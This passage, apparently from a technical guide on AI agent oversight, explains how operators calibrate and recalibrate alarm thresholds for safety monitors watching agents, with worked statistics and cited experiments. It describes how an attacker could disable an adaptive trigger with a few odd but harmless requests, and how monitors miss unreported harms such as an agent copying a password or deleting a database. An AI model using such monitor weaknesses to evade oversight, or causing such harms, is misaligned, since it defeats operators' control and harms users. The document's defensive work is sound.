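Here *e_t* is 1 if the trigger fired and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 1 percent and a γ of 0.005, each false alarm lowers the working limit by about half a percentage point, which raises the threshold. The limit returns to its previous value after 99 cases in which the trigger doesn't fire.

No matter how the traffic changes, the share of false alarms over *T* safe cases will differ from α by at most about 1/(γ*T*). With γ = 0.005, that is 0.2 percentage points over 100,000 cases and 2 points over 10,000. An operator who aims for 1 percent over 10,000 cases can therefore be sure only of staying below about 3 percent. A larger γ gives a tighter guarantee but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

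The guarantee covers only the average false alarm rate, so the rule can still leave the system unprotected for a time. If the working limit starts at 1 percent, three false alarms in a row push it below zero, which switches the trigger off until 97 cases have passed without an alarm. An attacker who knew this could disable the trigger on purpose by sending a few strange but harmless requests. The operator can prevent this by capping the threshold, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

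Most of the labels for this method come from reviewers, who already judge each alarm. Treating every case that raises no alarm as safe is nearly correct when unsafe actions are rare.

The same rule would be dangerous for controlling misses. It would raise the threshold slightly after each unsafe action the monitor caught and lower it a lot after each miss. If nobody discovers the misses, the operator makes only the upward adjustments, and the threshold climbs until the monitor catches almost nothing.

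### When to recalibrate

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose two rules for keeping thresholds up to date:

- Operators should define and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur.
- They should recalibrate thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to a safety filter or a significant distribution shift. They should log each recalibration decision and validate it.

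The proposal doesn't specify how wide the tolerances should be or how large a shift counts as significant. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring interval among the field's open questions.

An operator can work out a tolerance for false alarms from their ordinary variation. If agents take 10,000 safe actions a day and the false-positive rate is 1 percent, the operator should expect about 100 false alarms daily. If false alarms were independent, the daily count would nearly always fall between 70 and 130. In the earlier example, a rise in the average safe score to 0.5 would produce about 336, so the operator would notice on the first day. In practice, false alarms cluster, so the range will be wider and the operator has to estimate it from its own records.

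A tolerance for misses is much harder to check. Suppose there are five unsafe actions a month and the operator learns of all of them. At a miss rate of 25 percent, the monitor would miss four or more of the five in fewer than 2 percent of months, so four or more misses would be a reasonable signal that something had changed. But if the miss rate rose to 63 percent, that signal would appear in only 39 percent of months. Most operators would do worse, because they don't learn of every unsafe action.

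After an update to the monitor, the operator can run the new version on stored cases and choose a new threshold before deploying it. Stored cases are less useful after an update to the agent, because they record what the old agent did. The operator then needs sessions from the new agent. Until there are enough of them, the operator could return to a more cautious arrangement, such as manual approval for irreversible actions.

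Checking a recalibration means looking at both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked requests, case by case. In one experiment by Jing and colleagues, a small language model had to write out its reasons for each decision and often produced output the software couldn't read. The software blocked every request without a readable decision, so no forbidden request got through, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. Forcing the answers into a fixed format raised that to 71 and still let no forbidden request through. An operator who counted only prevented harm would have seen no difference between the two versions.

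Totals can also hide new mistakes. Jing and colleagues compared the fixed format with a simple request for a decision. With the fixed format, the model allowed some permitted requests that it had refused before, but in five of six runs it also refused other permitted requests that it had allowed.

Operators have the fewest labels for harm the monitor missed. A few come from random checks of unflagged traffic, and others come from people who notice damage. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The share may be quite different for agents. People are also more likely to report harm that is easy to see. A user will soon notice a deleted database but may never learn that an agent copied a password, so a threshold recalibrated on reported harm could still miss most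 leaks.
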